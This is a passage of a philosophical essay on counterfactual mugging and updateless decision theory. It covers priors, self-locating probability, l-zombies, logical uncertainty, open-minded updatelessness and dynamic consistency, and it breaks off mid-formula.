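# Counterfactual mugging: whether to change probabilities or utilities, and whether values extend to one's other selves

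## What is counterfactual mugging, and what could be changed to solve it?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. The agent has to decide whether to pay for a benefit that it could have received only if a coin had landed the other way. Nothing the agent does now will bring the benefit, because the coin has already landed, but before the toss, being willing to pay looked like a very good deal.

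People disagree about whether to pay, and those who would pay disagree about why. Some say the agent should keep using the probabilities it had before the toss. Others say that whether the agent has a reason to pay depends on whether it cares about the version of itself that saw the coin land the other way. Both explanations lead to the same act in the basic case, so it is hard to tell how much they differ.

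### The case

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) posed the problem on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices reliably and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. Nothing else depends on your answer. The question is whether you pay.

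(Some later writers swap the two sides of the coin. On Nesov's labels, tails brings the request and heads the possible reward.)

Nesov's setup rules out two easy ways to justify paying. An agent who knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused Omega, and would then lose less by paying on tails. But you hear of the game only after the coin has landed. You will also never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn you a useful reputation. Repetition could change the case, as an older, related example from Josh Korff shows. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported it in 2007, and a comment on *Counterfactual mugging* quotes it. Every day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road. If the gods favour travellers who give to beggars, a generous traveller may well end up richer herself over a lifetime. Nesov's agent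 plays only once and is asked to pay, so it has no later chance to gain.

The same problem can arise without Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to her opponent. He then estimates the probability that the card is high, and the higher his estimate, the more money Alice loses. She loses nothing if he is sure the card is low, 25¢ if he thinks the odds are even, and $1 if he is sure it is high. With a low card, Alice saves 25¢ by showing it. But if she shows her low cards, then hiding a card reveals that it is high. Showing only low cards costs her nothing half the time and $1 the other half, or 50¢ on average, while never showing always costs 25¢. So Alice with a low card is in the same position as the agent when the coin lands tails. She can give up 25¢ that she could keep, so that she would have lost less if she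 had drawn a high card.

### Probability, utility and policy

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before a given observation. Its *utility function* measures how good each outcome is for its purposes. Utility here is linear in money, so gaining $10,000 is a hundred times as good as losing $100 is bad, and dollars can stand in for utility. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* defines the *expected utility* of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the corresponding states of the world.

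The chapter adds the condition that the states must be independent of the acts. In its example, a student divides the future into "will pass" and "won't pass", notices that not studying is more fun either way, and decides not to study, even though studying affects whether she passes. An agent in the mugging makes the same mistake by dividing the possibilities into "Omega rewards me" and "Omega doesn't", because refusing then never looks worse than paying and sometimes looks $100 better. Dividing them into heads and tails avoids this, since the agent's decision can't affect how a fair coin lands.

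A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In the mugging, the agent has a decision to make only when Omega asks it to pay, so it has two policies to choose from.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss | Expected value once the agent has seen tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

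Before the toss, each side of the coin has probability 0.5, and paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. When the agent sees tails, it *updates* by replacing its prior with probabilities conditional on what it has observed. Any possibility the observation excludes, here heads, gets probability zero. Paying is now worth 0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = −$100, because the probabilities have changed while the payoffs have stayed the same.

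Thinking in terms of policies does not lead an agent to pay if it has already updated on the coin flip, because "pay if asked" is still worth −$100 to an agent certain of tails. The reasoning that leads an agent to pay depends on choosing by the prior, so *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers to call it "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection".

The $4,950 advantage assumes that Omega always predicts correctly, but paying is still better on average if Omega is only slightly better than chance. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability *r*. On heads, someone who would pay collects with probability *r*, and someone who would refuse collects only if Omega makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − *r*. Before the toss, the expected gain from paying rather than refusing is 5,000(2*r* − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive for any *r* above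 0.505.

The figure depends more on what else the prior contains. Commenters under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a refuser can expect $10,000*p* and a payer $4,950(1 − *p*), so refusing is the better policy once *p* exceeds about a third. Few people would put the chance of No-mega near that high once they had met Omega. But an agent that decides by its prior is supposed to use the probability it assigned before meeting Omega, and Nesov doesn't specify what that was.

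### Why the standard theories refuse

Decision theorists mostly argue about two theories, which Kment describes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. Under evidential decision theory, how choiceworthy an option is depends on its evidential connections to possible outcomes. Under causal decision theory, it depends on the agent's beliefs about the option's causal connections to those outcomes.

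Causal and evidential agents choose differently in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave a smaller sum in an open box. A causal agent takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what is already in them. An evidential agent leaves the smaller sum, because doing so is strong evidence that the closed box is full.

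In the mugging, the causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. The causal agent keeps its money because handing over $100 would lose it $100 and cause nothing good. For the evidential agent, paying is strong evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, but that prediction matters only if the coin lands heads. The agent has just learned that it landed tails, so paying is no evidence that it will receive the prize.

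Either agent might have bound itself to pay if someone had raised the matter early enough. How early depends on the theory, according to abramdemski and JoshuaFox, in *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference article. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running the scan as a simulation. A causal agent would commit itself before the scan, because the simulation's behaviour would then be an effect of the commitment. After the scan it would refuse to commit, even with the coin still hidden. An evidential agent would commit at any point until it learns how the coin fell, provided that it regards its own choice as correlated with the simulation's. (Whether it is irrational to go back on what one's earlier self would have chosen is a separate dispute.)

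In abramdemski and JoshuaFox's account, the agents' refusal depends on the assumption that they give no probability to being the simulation themselves.

### What one could change

The argument for paying failed when the probability of heads went to zero. Anyone who still thinks the agent should pay has to find a way to bring the $10,000 back into the calculation.

One way to solve the problem is to make the agent *updateless*, so that it chooses the policy that is best by its prior and follows it whatever it then observes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) credits this idea to Wei Dai, whose 2009 updateless decision theory has it as one of two main ingredients. *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified version of Dai's theory, accepts that updating is the right way to form beliefs about the coin and objects only to using the updated probabilities to calculate expected utility. An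 updateless agent can therefore be certain that the coin landed tails and still pay.

Another way is to update on all the evidence, then ask whether the agent doing so is real or simulated. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent in detail, the simulation also seems to see Omega ask for $100. An agent facing the request might then be the real person on tails, or it might be the simulation whose answer decides whether a real person on heads gets $10,000. A *self-locating probability* is the probability that one is a particular person, copy or moment among several that fit one's evidence. Let *q* be the agent's probability of being the simulation on which the reward depends, and suppose that a simulated $100 costs nobody anything. Paying is then worth 10,000*q* − 100(1 − *q*), which is positive once *q* exceeds 1/101, or about one percent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a similar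 reading of a case in which a blackmailer with a virus predicts its victim's response. On that reading, the victim in a sense acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is merely part of the prediction.

This second approach doesn't apply if Omega predicts without running a simulation, for example by studying how similar people have behaved. It also requires the simulated agent to care whether someone outside the simulation gets rich. If the agent cares only about its own experiences, a high *q* gives it no reason to pay.

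One might instead extend the utility function to the *other self*, the one who saw heads. The agent's utility for the tails outcome would then have to depend on what its policy would have brought on heads. Assigning a high utility to the heads outcomes themselves has no effect, because they have probability zero after the update and so add nothing to expected utility. Suppose the agent gives each dollar that the other self would have received a weight *w*, compared with a dollar of its own. Paying is now worth −100 + 10,000*w* even to an agent that is certain of tails, so paying is worthwhile if *w* is above 0.01.

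Ordinary altruism doesn't supply that weight. *SUDT* illustrates this with a version of the mugging in which the prize is humanity's survival. Omega's coin had a one in a thousand chance of landing on the side that leads Omega to ask, and it landed on that side. One answer now saves everyone. The other dooms everyone, but would have saved them in the 999 cases out of a thousand in which the coin landed the other way. A perfectly selfless agent that updates on the coin's result will give the first answer. It would prefer the second out of concern alone only if it cared about people in a *branch*, or possible course of events, that its evidence has ruled out.

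The two kinds of change can also be combined. The simulation argument needs both, since the agent must give some probability to being the simulation and have some concern for the person outside. Even the updateless answer depends on the agent's utilities, as a commenter on *SUDT* pointed out. An agent that is indifferent to what happens in any world it knows it does not occupy will still refuse to pay under the updateless rule, because a $10,000 prize on heads is worth nothing to it. The post's author replied that an agent's values are part of the problem description, and that it is not a decision theory's job to constrain them. That seems right, but it means the updateless rule leads to payment only if the agent already cares about what happens in the heads branch.

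Finally, one can say that the agent should refuse and that nothing needs fixing. From the agent's current perspective, paying is a loss. *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that the increase in expected value goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and that whether there is an increase depends entirely on one's prior. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) examines reasons to act as Dai's theory recommends, but it also starts by granting that, to a first approximation, the updateless act is bad from the agent's current perspective.

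A refuser can grant that it would have been wise to commit to paying before the toss, but nobody did. The usual reply, made early in the comments on Nesov's post, is that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when Omega asks, you had better pay when Omega asks. Another commenter answered that this wish comes too late, because the coin has landed and the chances are no longer even.

Everyday examples are of limited help here. One commenter imagined a sweepstakes van calling while you are out, with two tickets left at $100 each, one of them worth $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you, picks the loser, and asks for his $100 back. Most of us would pay Bob, but as others in the thread pointed out, he is a friend and we would like him to do us such favours again. Without those facts, the case is like Omega's, and the intuition that we should pay is much weaker. Someone who refuses to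 pay Omega might even accept the proposal in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* that the pull towards paying comes from something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. Someone who feels that pull could pay for that reason and leave expected utility theory unchanged.

### Which other self?

How plausible it is to care about the other self depends on what that self is. People who discuss these problems often speak of "parallel selves", but they can mean quite different things by the term.

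On the most ordinary reading of the mugging, the coin landed tails, so the self who would have seen heads does not exist and never will. An agent that pays gives up real money for a merely possible person.

Copies that exist in the same world are a different case. In one of the problems in *SUDT*, Omega makes a million copies of the agent and puts them in green or red rooms, in proportions that depend on a coin toss. All of these copies exist, and what one does can affect the others. Omega's simulation of the agent would also be such a copy if it is detailed enough to count as a self. Nesov says only that Omega can compute what you would have done, so his case may or may not contain a copy, depending on how Omega makes its predictions.

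An agent's other selves could also be its successors in a branching universe. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch. If Omega tosses a quantum coin, one successor of the agent sees tails and hands over $100, and another, with the same memories up to the toss, sees heads and receives $10,000. Paying then looks much like giving up $100 so that a very close relative gets $10,000.

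Nesov anticipated this in a postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging*, where he stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming share of the many worlds, so that almost no successor sees heads. Someone who would pay on a quantum coin but refuse on Nesov's isn't necessarily inconsistent, because she may care only about people who exist.

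## What does it cost to keep deciding by one's original probabilities?

The updateless rule that leads an agent to pay Omega also has consequences that are harder to accept. These are easier to see when the rule is stated in full.

### The rule

In *SUDT*, Benja Fallenstein builds a decision problem out of a few parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds *w* | The ways things could be, apart from the agent's choices | Heads, tails |
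| Prior *P* | A probability for each world | ½ each |
| Situations *s* | What the agent might perceive and remember when it has to choose | Omega asks for $100 |
| Actions | What the agent can do in each situation | Pay, refuse |
| Policy π | One action for every situation | Pay if asked, or refuse if asked |
| Outcome *o*(*w*, π) | What happens in world *w* if the agent's policy is π | A gain of $10,000, a loss of $100, or nothing |
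| Utility *u* | How good each outcome is | Dollars |

The agent should choose the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior:

EU(π) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *u*(*o*(*w*, π))

The sum covers all the possible worlds. For "pay if asked", it combines the $10,000 gained on heads, where Omega predicts payment, with the $100 lost on tails, giving the $4,950 found earlier. For refusing, the sum is zero, so paying is the better policy. The agent considers what it has observed only after choosing the policy. Omega has asked, so the agent pays.

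The formula represents Omega's prediction by making the outcome on heads depend on a policy that the agent never gets to carry out. But it doesn't represent the fact that Omega asks only on tails. Fallenstein remarks that this omission makes it hard to see why anyone would refuse. Someone who does refuse will say that the omitted fact is what matters.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different actions in different situations. For example, a policy can be "take an umbrella if the sky is grey". Suppose the outcome in each world depends only on what the agent does in the one situation it meets there. Expected utility is then a sum of separate parts, one for each situation, and the agent maximises each part by doing what it would have done by updating. The two ways of deciding can differ only where the agent's response to one observation affects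 what happens in worlds where it observes something else, as it does when a predictor acts on what it expects that response to be.

Wei Dai's original theory appeared on LessWrong in August 2009, less than five months after Nesov's puzzle. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks how a decision algorithm should choose its output, given its own source code and a record of all its memories and sensory data. (He did not yet call the theory "updateless", as *Timeline of decision theory* notes.) McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version in which the algorithm considers every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs. Before looking at its input, it computes

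EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of the course of events *E* if the agent implements *f*. It then applies the best mapping to whatever input it receives. Dai's *M* allows the probabilities of events to depend on the policy, while Fallenstein's *P* is fixed. A commenter on *SUDT* pointed out that the simpler rule in effect assumes that all coins land before anyone acts, and asked what happens if Omega tosses one in response to the agent's choice. For the mugging, this makes no difference.

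### Where does the one-half come from?

Both versions need a prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the one-half in the calculation comes from. Someone who reads about the game before playing it can answer easily, because for all she knows the coin could land either way. Nesov's agent hears of the coin only after it has landed, but not long before, the agent could not have known the result. In Fallenstein's blue-sky mugging, there is not even such a time.

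In this version, Omega makes its usual request but says that it tossed the coin a million years ago. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have turned the sky green. People have always seen a blue sky, so they have always had evidence that the coin landed on the losing side.

In 2010 Fallenstein thought you should refuse. On this view, the only reason to pay in the ordinary case was that an agent expecting such offers would want to rewrite itself beforehand into one that pays. Someone who grew up under a blue sky never had a motive to rewrite herself to do better if the sky were green.

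The blue sky may not remove all the relevant ignorance, though. Before Omega spoke, you knew that the sky was blue but not that blue was the losing colour. For all you knew, blue was the winning colour and Omega was about to give you $10,000, provided you would have paid under a green sky. So you could have had a motive to become someone who pays in all such deals, whatever the colour of the sky. Whether Fallenstein's early argument works depends on whether ignorance of the deal's terms counts, or only ignorance of the coin.

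Fallenstein later decided that you should pay after all, for a different reason. An *l-zombie*, short for "logical philosophical zombie", is a possible person whose thoughts are a computation that nobody ever runs, so she isn't conscious. If the coin had turned the sky green, we who remember a blue sky would be l-zombies. Omega could still work out what we would have answered, and our answer would then affect a world that doesn't contain us.

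Fallenstein accepts that having experiences is a reason to believe we exist. If everyone reasons "I have experiences, so I exist", then every such thought that somebody actually has is true. The l-zombies would be wrong, but their mistakes usually do no harm, because nothing depends on what they would decide. That changes when a predictor consults them. An l-zombie reasons exactly as you do, so if your reasoning leads you to refuse, she refuses too, and the people under the green sky lose the prize. Fallenstein therefore concludes that you should pay, though you shouldn't feel cheerful about it, since you are almost certainly in the world that loses.

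Fallenstein doesn't claim that any l-zombies exist. If the universe is big enough, every possible mind may exist somewhere. *SUDT* argues that this would make the case for paying even clearer, because someone with exactly your experiences would exist in the other world too, and her choice would have effects there.

Fallenstein's second reason for changing position was that updating seems to go wrong when your choice affects whether you are there to make it. Omega wakes you in 2100 and gives you a button that will kill you painfully if you press it. It explains that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case you would have woken up without a button. Suppose the two fates were equally likely in advance and Omega's predictions are right 99 percent of the time. Given that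 you have the button, the probability that humanity has flourished is 99 percent if you press it and 1 percent if you don't. An agent that cares about humanity and compares those figures will press. But pressing has no effect on what became of humanity. By the prior, humanity has a 50 percent chance of flourishing under either policy, and pressing only adds your death, so an updateless agent doesn't press.

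A causal agent that has updated also doesn't press the button, because pressing it doesn't cause anyone to have survived. The button case therefore counts against only one way of using updated probabilities.

The idea of l-zombies explains how an answer given under a blue sky could matter under a green one, but it doesn't show that the person under the blue sky, who does exist, should accept a loss for that reason. If she judges her decisions by their results in the world she lives in, she can agree with everything Fallenstein says about l-zombies and still keep her money.

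Even if she pays, it is now hard to say where the probability of one-half comes from. No one has ever been undecided about the colour of the sky, so the prior can't be what anyone once believed. An agent could go back to the beliefs it held yesterday, or in childhood, or to some imaginary state before it knew anything. Its childhood beliefs may include a religion it has since given up. Going back may not work anyway, because to solve the mugging the agent has to forget how the coin landed while remembering how the game works and that Omega is honest, and Nesov's agent learned all of this at once.

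Decision puzzles tend to hide the difficulty. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, observes that the story has Omega announce tails, and that we then construct a prior of fifty-fifty ourselves before applying the updateless rule. Constructing it takes judgement, and the rule gives no help with that. (One could also treat the prior as a measure of how much each world matters instead of how likely it is, but one would still have to choose the numbers.)

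### Acting on a possibility one knows to be false

Even if the agent has found a prior it is happy with, it still pays $100 for the sake of the case in which the coin landed heads, though it knows the coin landed tails.

Some philosophers think that no acceptable theory could recommend acting this way. Wolfgang Schwarz argues this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of Dai's theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put forward. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the player can see whether the predictor has left her the large sum. Schwarz says she should take both boxes, because that guarantees her $1,000 more than taking one. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000, but he still considers those who take one box irrational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision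 theory as commitment* reports that the philosopher William MacAskill also regards recommendations of this kind as a decisive objection to a theory, and that the two sides have reached an impasse.

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem can point out that they are rich, but someone who has just paid Omega on tails can't. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls cases of the first kind "all-upside" and cases of the second kind "mixed-upside". Its all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. If the agent uses that knowledge, it takes both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this leaves it only the small sum. If it decides as though it had never looked, the same agent that ignored the information gets the large sum.

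The mugging is a mixed-upside case, since only the self on heads gains. *Two Types of Updatelessness* gives an example of a decision theory that handles the all-upside cases and still refuses to pay Omega. This weakens a common argument for paying, because an agent can do well against predictors in Newcomb's problem without accepting a rule that also has it pay on tails.

A stronger argument for the updateless rule comes from a case where the evidence makes a possibility very unlikely but doesn't exclude it. *SUDT* takes this case from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. On heads, it asks all of them to choose between H and T, and humanity survives only if they all choose H. On tails, it asks only one person, picked at random, and humanity survives only if she chooses T.

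If everyone's policy is to choose H, humanity survives with probability 1/1,000. If *n* people would choose T, where *n* is at least one, the probability is 999/1,000 × *n*/1,000,000, which reaches 99.9 percent when all million would. Everyone should therefore choose T, judging by the prior. But a person is far more likely to be asked if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, so once Omega asks her, the odds are about a thousand to one that it landed heads. If she also assumes that the others will reach the same answer as she does, choosing H seems to be the way to save humanity. If all million people reason this way, humanity dies in 999 cases out of a thousand.

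T is clearly the better plan. Fallenstein argues that the person in the room should choose it for the same reason that Nesov's agent should pay: both act to benefit worlds that their evidence counts against. But she can choose T and still update. If she takes the other people's choices as given and expects them all to choose T, her answer makes no difference on heads, because the others have already doomed everyone. On tails, only her answer counts, and it has to be T. She therefore does best by choosing T even if the odds against tails are a thousand to one. The disaster came from combining the updated odds with the assumption that everyone's choice changes with hers. Nesov's agent can't justify paying in this way, because its answer can't do any good on tails.

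### When the coin is a digit of pi

Omega can use a distant digit of π instead of a coin. It announces that if the digit is even, it will pay $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over $100 had the digit been odd. The digit turns out to be odd, and Omega asks for the $100.

An agent that loses on a mathematical digit can't console itself, as it could with a coin, that the digit is even in another branch of the universe or would have been even with different luck. On the usual axioms, a mathematical truth has probability one from the start, so an ideal reasoner would never have given the digit a fifty-fifty chance of being even. The one-half can only reflect how little the agent had worked out. An updateless agent must therefore decide how much mathematics its prior may contain. If the prior contains too much, the agent already knows the digit and refuses to pay. If it contains too little,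 the agent may not understand the game, and its policy could be anything.

The discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* did not settle which logical facts an agent should take into account when it fixes its policy. Suppose Omega asks whether some huge number is prime. A few quick tests will shift the odds without settling the matter, and it is unclear how many the agent should run before it fixes its policy. In a much easier case, Omega might say that it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if you would give it $1 otherwise. Few people will feel that they ought to pay, since the second prime is 3. One commenter proposed taking the probability from the way Omega chose its statement. Paying may be a good policy across all the offers Omega might make if it is as likely to pick truths as falsehoods, but it is a bad policy if Omega looks for falsehoods. This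 seems a sensible way to treat the second prime, but it requires a prior over kinds of Omega, and the agent may have even less idea where to get that.

Another commenter tried to show that a limited reasoner would pay. In his model, the agent can search only short proofs. Omega can search proofs of medium length, which is enough to predict the agent, but only a long proof can settle the mathematical question. The agent finds a short proof that paying brings −$100 under one answer to the question and $10,000 under the other, for a total of $9,900. It finds no proof that refusing brings more, so it pays.

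The agent can't prove that the question is hard, so it can't rule out that Omega has a medium-length proof that the digit is even. In that case, "If the digit is odd, the agent pays" would be true of every agent, because the digit isn't odd, and Omega would also reward agents that refuse. The agent in the model pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Its critics might reasonably say that it is right to pay but does so for the wrong reason. The reply was that an agent could judge from experience that a question is hard without having to prove it. That may be so, but an agent that picks its policy before thinking for long may pick a terrible one.

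An updateless agent can learn how an ordinary coin landed and still pay. A mathematical fact is harder to set aside, because the agent uses mathematics to work out which policy is best. If it uses everything it can prove, it will use the digit. To avoid this, it has to decide which theorems to ignore without letting those theorems influence the decision. It also has good reason to learn as much mathematics as it can for other purposes. No one seems to have found a general rule that gives it all the benefits of learning and all the benefits of acting as if it hadn't learned.

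### What the prior left out

A prior can also omit possibilities that matter because the agent could not think of them when fixing it. The earlier an agent fixes its prior, the more it is likely to omit.

Agents that face predictors have a reason to fix their policies early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If one driver is known never to swerve, the other does best to swerve. An updateless agent can exploit this by adopting a policy of never swerving, provided its opponent can predict that policy. But if two such agents meet, and each has a prior on which most drivers swerve, they crash.

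*Open-minded updatelessness* uses a version of Chicken to examine what happens when an agent's prior has a gap. Alice is driving towards a predictor, who moves first, and she sees his move before making hers. A normal predictor gives way if he foresees that Alice would drive on regardless, while a crazy one always drives on. For illustration, let winning be worth 1 to Alice, giving way 0 and a crash −9, and let *c* be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Always driving on is worth (1 − *c*) − 9*c*, or 1 − 10*c*. A policy of giving way if he drives on is worth 0, because both kinds of predictor will drive on against it. She should therefore be ready to give way if *c* is above one in ten.

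Now suppose that it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor could be crazy. By her prior, always driving on is certain to win. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and she realises that he might be crazy. A "closed-minded" updateless agent keeps to its original policy, and crashes if the predictor is crazy. An "open-minded" one asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it could have conceived of everything it can conceive of now, and follows the best policy by that prior. An open-minded Alice adds the missing hypothesis with the weight she thinks it should have had, but doesn't update on the fact that the predictor is driving at her. She swerves if that weight is more than one in ten.

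A normal predictor can exploit this by driving at Alice, because he foresees that she will then think of crazy predictors and give way. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of manipulation. It favours following the revised prior and accepting that the agent will sometimes be exploited. That seems the better choice, since an agent that is never open to new hypotheses is safe from the normal predictor only because it is willing to crash into the crazy one.

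Whether an open-minded agent pays Omega depends on what it adds to its prior. Hearing that the coin landed tails reveals no new possibility, so the coin keeps its probability of one-half, and the agent would pay if it had nothing else to add. But the agent may never have thought of Omega before. Once it does, it may also think of No-mega, who rewards refusers, and if it gives the two equal weight, it will refuse. It can't give Omega more weight on the grounds that Omega turned up, because that would be updating. To justify paying, it needs a reason to think Omega was more likely than No-mega all along, such as that someone who wants money has more use for people who pay.

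### Can an updateless agent learn?

Demski's defence of open-mindedness goes further. It begins with a case in which Omega comes back a week after you have paid and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Omega will return every week for ever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week to anyone who would have kept paying after tails. Judged by the prior, paying every week is as good a bargain as paying once, so an updateless agent never stops. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people who were happy to pay at first will feel foolish, and more so if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

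Demski later acknowledged that not everyone shares the feeling. Some commenters were content to keep paying, and one compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for payment in instalments. The comparison seems right as far as the coin is concerned, because if the first payment was justified, nothing has happened since to make the next one less justified. Someone who finds the hundredth payment absurd therefore has a reason to reconsider the first.

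Demski's other example doesn't rely on patience. In it, an agent's prior gives it an even chance of being born on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay Omega in order to please lizards it knows it will never meet. The lizards have the same effect as No-mega, but they are harder to dismiss as an invention, because an agent that is to learn about an unfamiliar world has to begin with a broad prior, which will contain many strange hypotheses. An agent that updates can discard these as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent can't discard the ones about what it would be rewarded for elsewhere. Demski conceded to a commenter that some of these hypotheses may cancel out, since there could also be lizards that punish updating, but thought it unlikely that all of them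 would.

A commenter objected that an updateless agent can learn by choosing a policy that depends on what it finds out. Suppose an agent assigns a prior of one-half to rainbows being what has value and one-half to puppies. Filling its world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter. Finding out which matters and then making it has an expected value of 95, while always making rainbows has one of 50, so the agent learns. Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis is about its own world. Suppose instead that if rainbows matter, they matter equally in the world where the evidence points to puppies, and the same for puppies. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while following the evidence is still worth 95, so the agent has no reason to use the evidence.

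To prevent this, Demski considers requiring an updateless agent to take each piece of evidence into its prior eventually, even if slowly. Such an agent would pay Omega on a fresh coin but stop paying if Omega kept returning to an old one. It would presumably refuse under the blue sky, because it took in the sky's colour long ago, and so it would agree with Fallenstein's original view. Demski doesn't insist that this requirement is correct, and one clear drawback is that an agent that knows it will stop paying after a while can expect, by its prior, to lose money by stopping.

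Demski also sketches a bargain between your self on heads and your self on tails. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will come five times. You choose the number of payments *k* to maximise the product of your final wealth on tails and on heads, (500 − 100*k*) × (500 + 10,000*k*). Two payments give 300 × 20,500, or 6.15 million, and three give 200 × 30,500, or 6.1 million, so you pay twice and then refuse. Demski presents this only as a toy calculation. As he says, the self on heads has nothing to offer the self on tails in return, so it is hard to see why they would strike a bargain.

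Demski's main argument is that we don't know what our prior is. Suppose we could build a machine that follows the updateless rule, and we had narrowed its prior down to two candidates. We can't tell which is right, but the machine will be able to, and acting on a mixture of the two would be disastrous as judged by the right one. We would want the machine to find out which prior is right and switch to it. Demski argues that we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to use, and so we should let what we learn correct our prior, even if we stay updateless about other things.

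This is a good reason not to treat one's first prior as final, and it doesn't change the answer to Nesov's original case. Giving a fair coin a probability of one-half was reasonable, so seeing tails doesn't correct a mistake, and the agent still pays. The right response to the digit of π is much less clear. One could say that an even digit was a real possibility for a reasoner as limited as we are, or that giving it one-half was an error, now corrected by calculation. Demski is unsure how to distinguish correcting a prior from merely updating it. Without that distinction, an agent in the harder cases can describe either paying or refusing as open-minded.

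Another advantage often claimed for a fixed prior is that an updateless agent would never want to rewrite itself. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem to that effect. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents that follow several versions of the updateless rule keep their properties over time. Such results can show when an agent would approve of staying as it is. But the agent judges this by its own prior, so an agent whose prior is full of lizards could also approve of itself.

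## Is it irrational to reject a plan one's earlier self would have chosen?

The drawbacks of deciding by a fixed prior might be worth accepting if deciding any other way were irrational. The usual argument that it is irrational rests on the agent's earlier point of view. Before the toss, the agent would have wanted itself to pay on tails, and its aims have not changed since.

### The argument from the earlier self

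In full, the argument runs:

1. Before the toss, the agent prefers the policy of paying, worth $4,950 on average, to the policy of refusing, worth nothing.
2. After the toss, the agent has the same values as before.
3. Agents with the same values should not undo each other's plans.
4. So an agent that sees tails should pay.

Nesov's agent learns of the game too late to have had any such preference, so the first premise can only be about what the agent would have preferred. The argument is easier to assess if Omega explains the game a day ahead and makes its prediction afterwards. Both causal and evidential agents would then have a real earlier self who wants the later self to follow the policy of paying.

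The second premise distinguishes the mugging from more familiar broken plans. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes the economist Peter Hammond's example of someone who would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. Once she is addicted, she will prefer to carry on. Her plan fails because her preferences change, whereas the agent that sees tails still wants money as much as before.

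The third premise is a version of *dynamic consistency*, the property that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. On Lotito's account, an agent is inconsistent if it changes its plan without having learned anything new. Learning that the coin landed tails does not excuse the agent, because its plan already allowed for that result. A plan for an uncertain future specifies what to do in each event, and "pay if asked" was a plan for tails in particular.

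But an agent can keep to all its plans without ever paying Omega. In the terms that Lotito reviews, a *sophisticated* agent works out in advance which plans it would abandon, rejects those, and adopts the best of the rest. If it foresees that it will refuse to pay when the coin lands tails, it never plans to pay, so it has no plan to abandon. A *resolute* agent adopts the paying plan and carries it out on tails, even though it would then rather keep the money. The resolute agent expects $4,950 from the game and the sophisticated agent expects nothing. Showing that the sophisticated agent has made a mistake requires the more demanding premise that an agent should act as an earlier self with the same values would have wanted it to, whether or not that self adopted the plan.

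### Why plans and later choices usually agree

In ordinary decisions, what the earlier self would want and what the later self chooses are the same, which can make the demanding premise look obvious. They are the same because of how expected utility adds up. Suppose the agent will make one of several observations *s*, with probabilities *p*(*s*), and plans to do *a*(*s*) if it observes *s*. If the payoff after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the plan is worth

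EU = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *a*(*s*))

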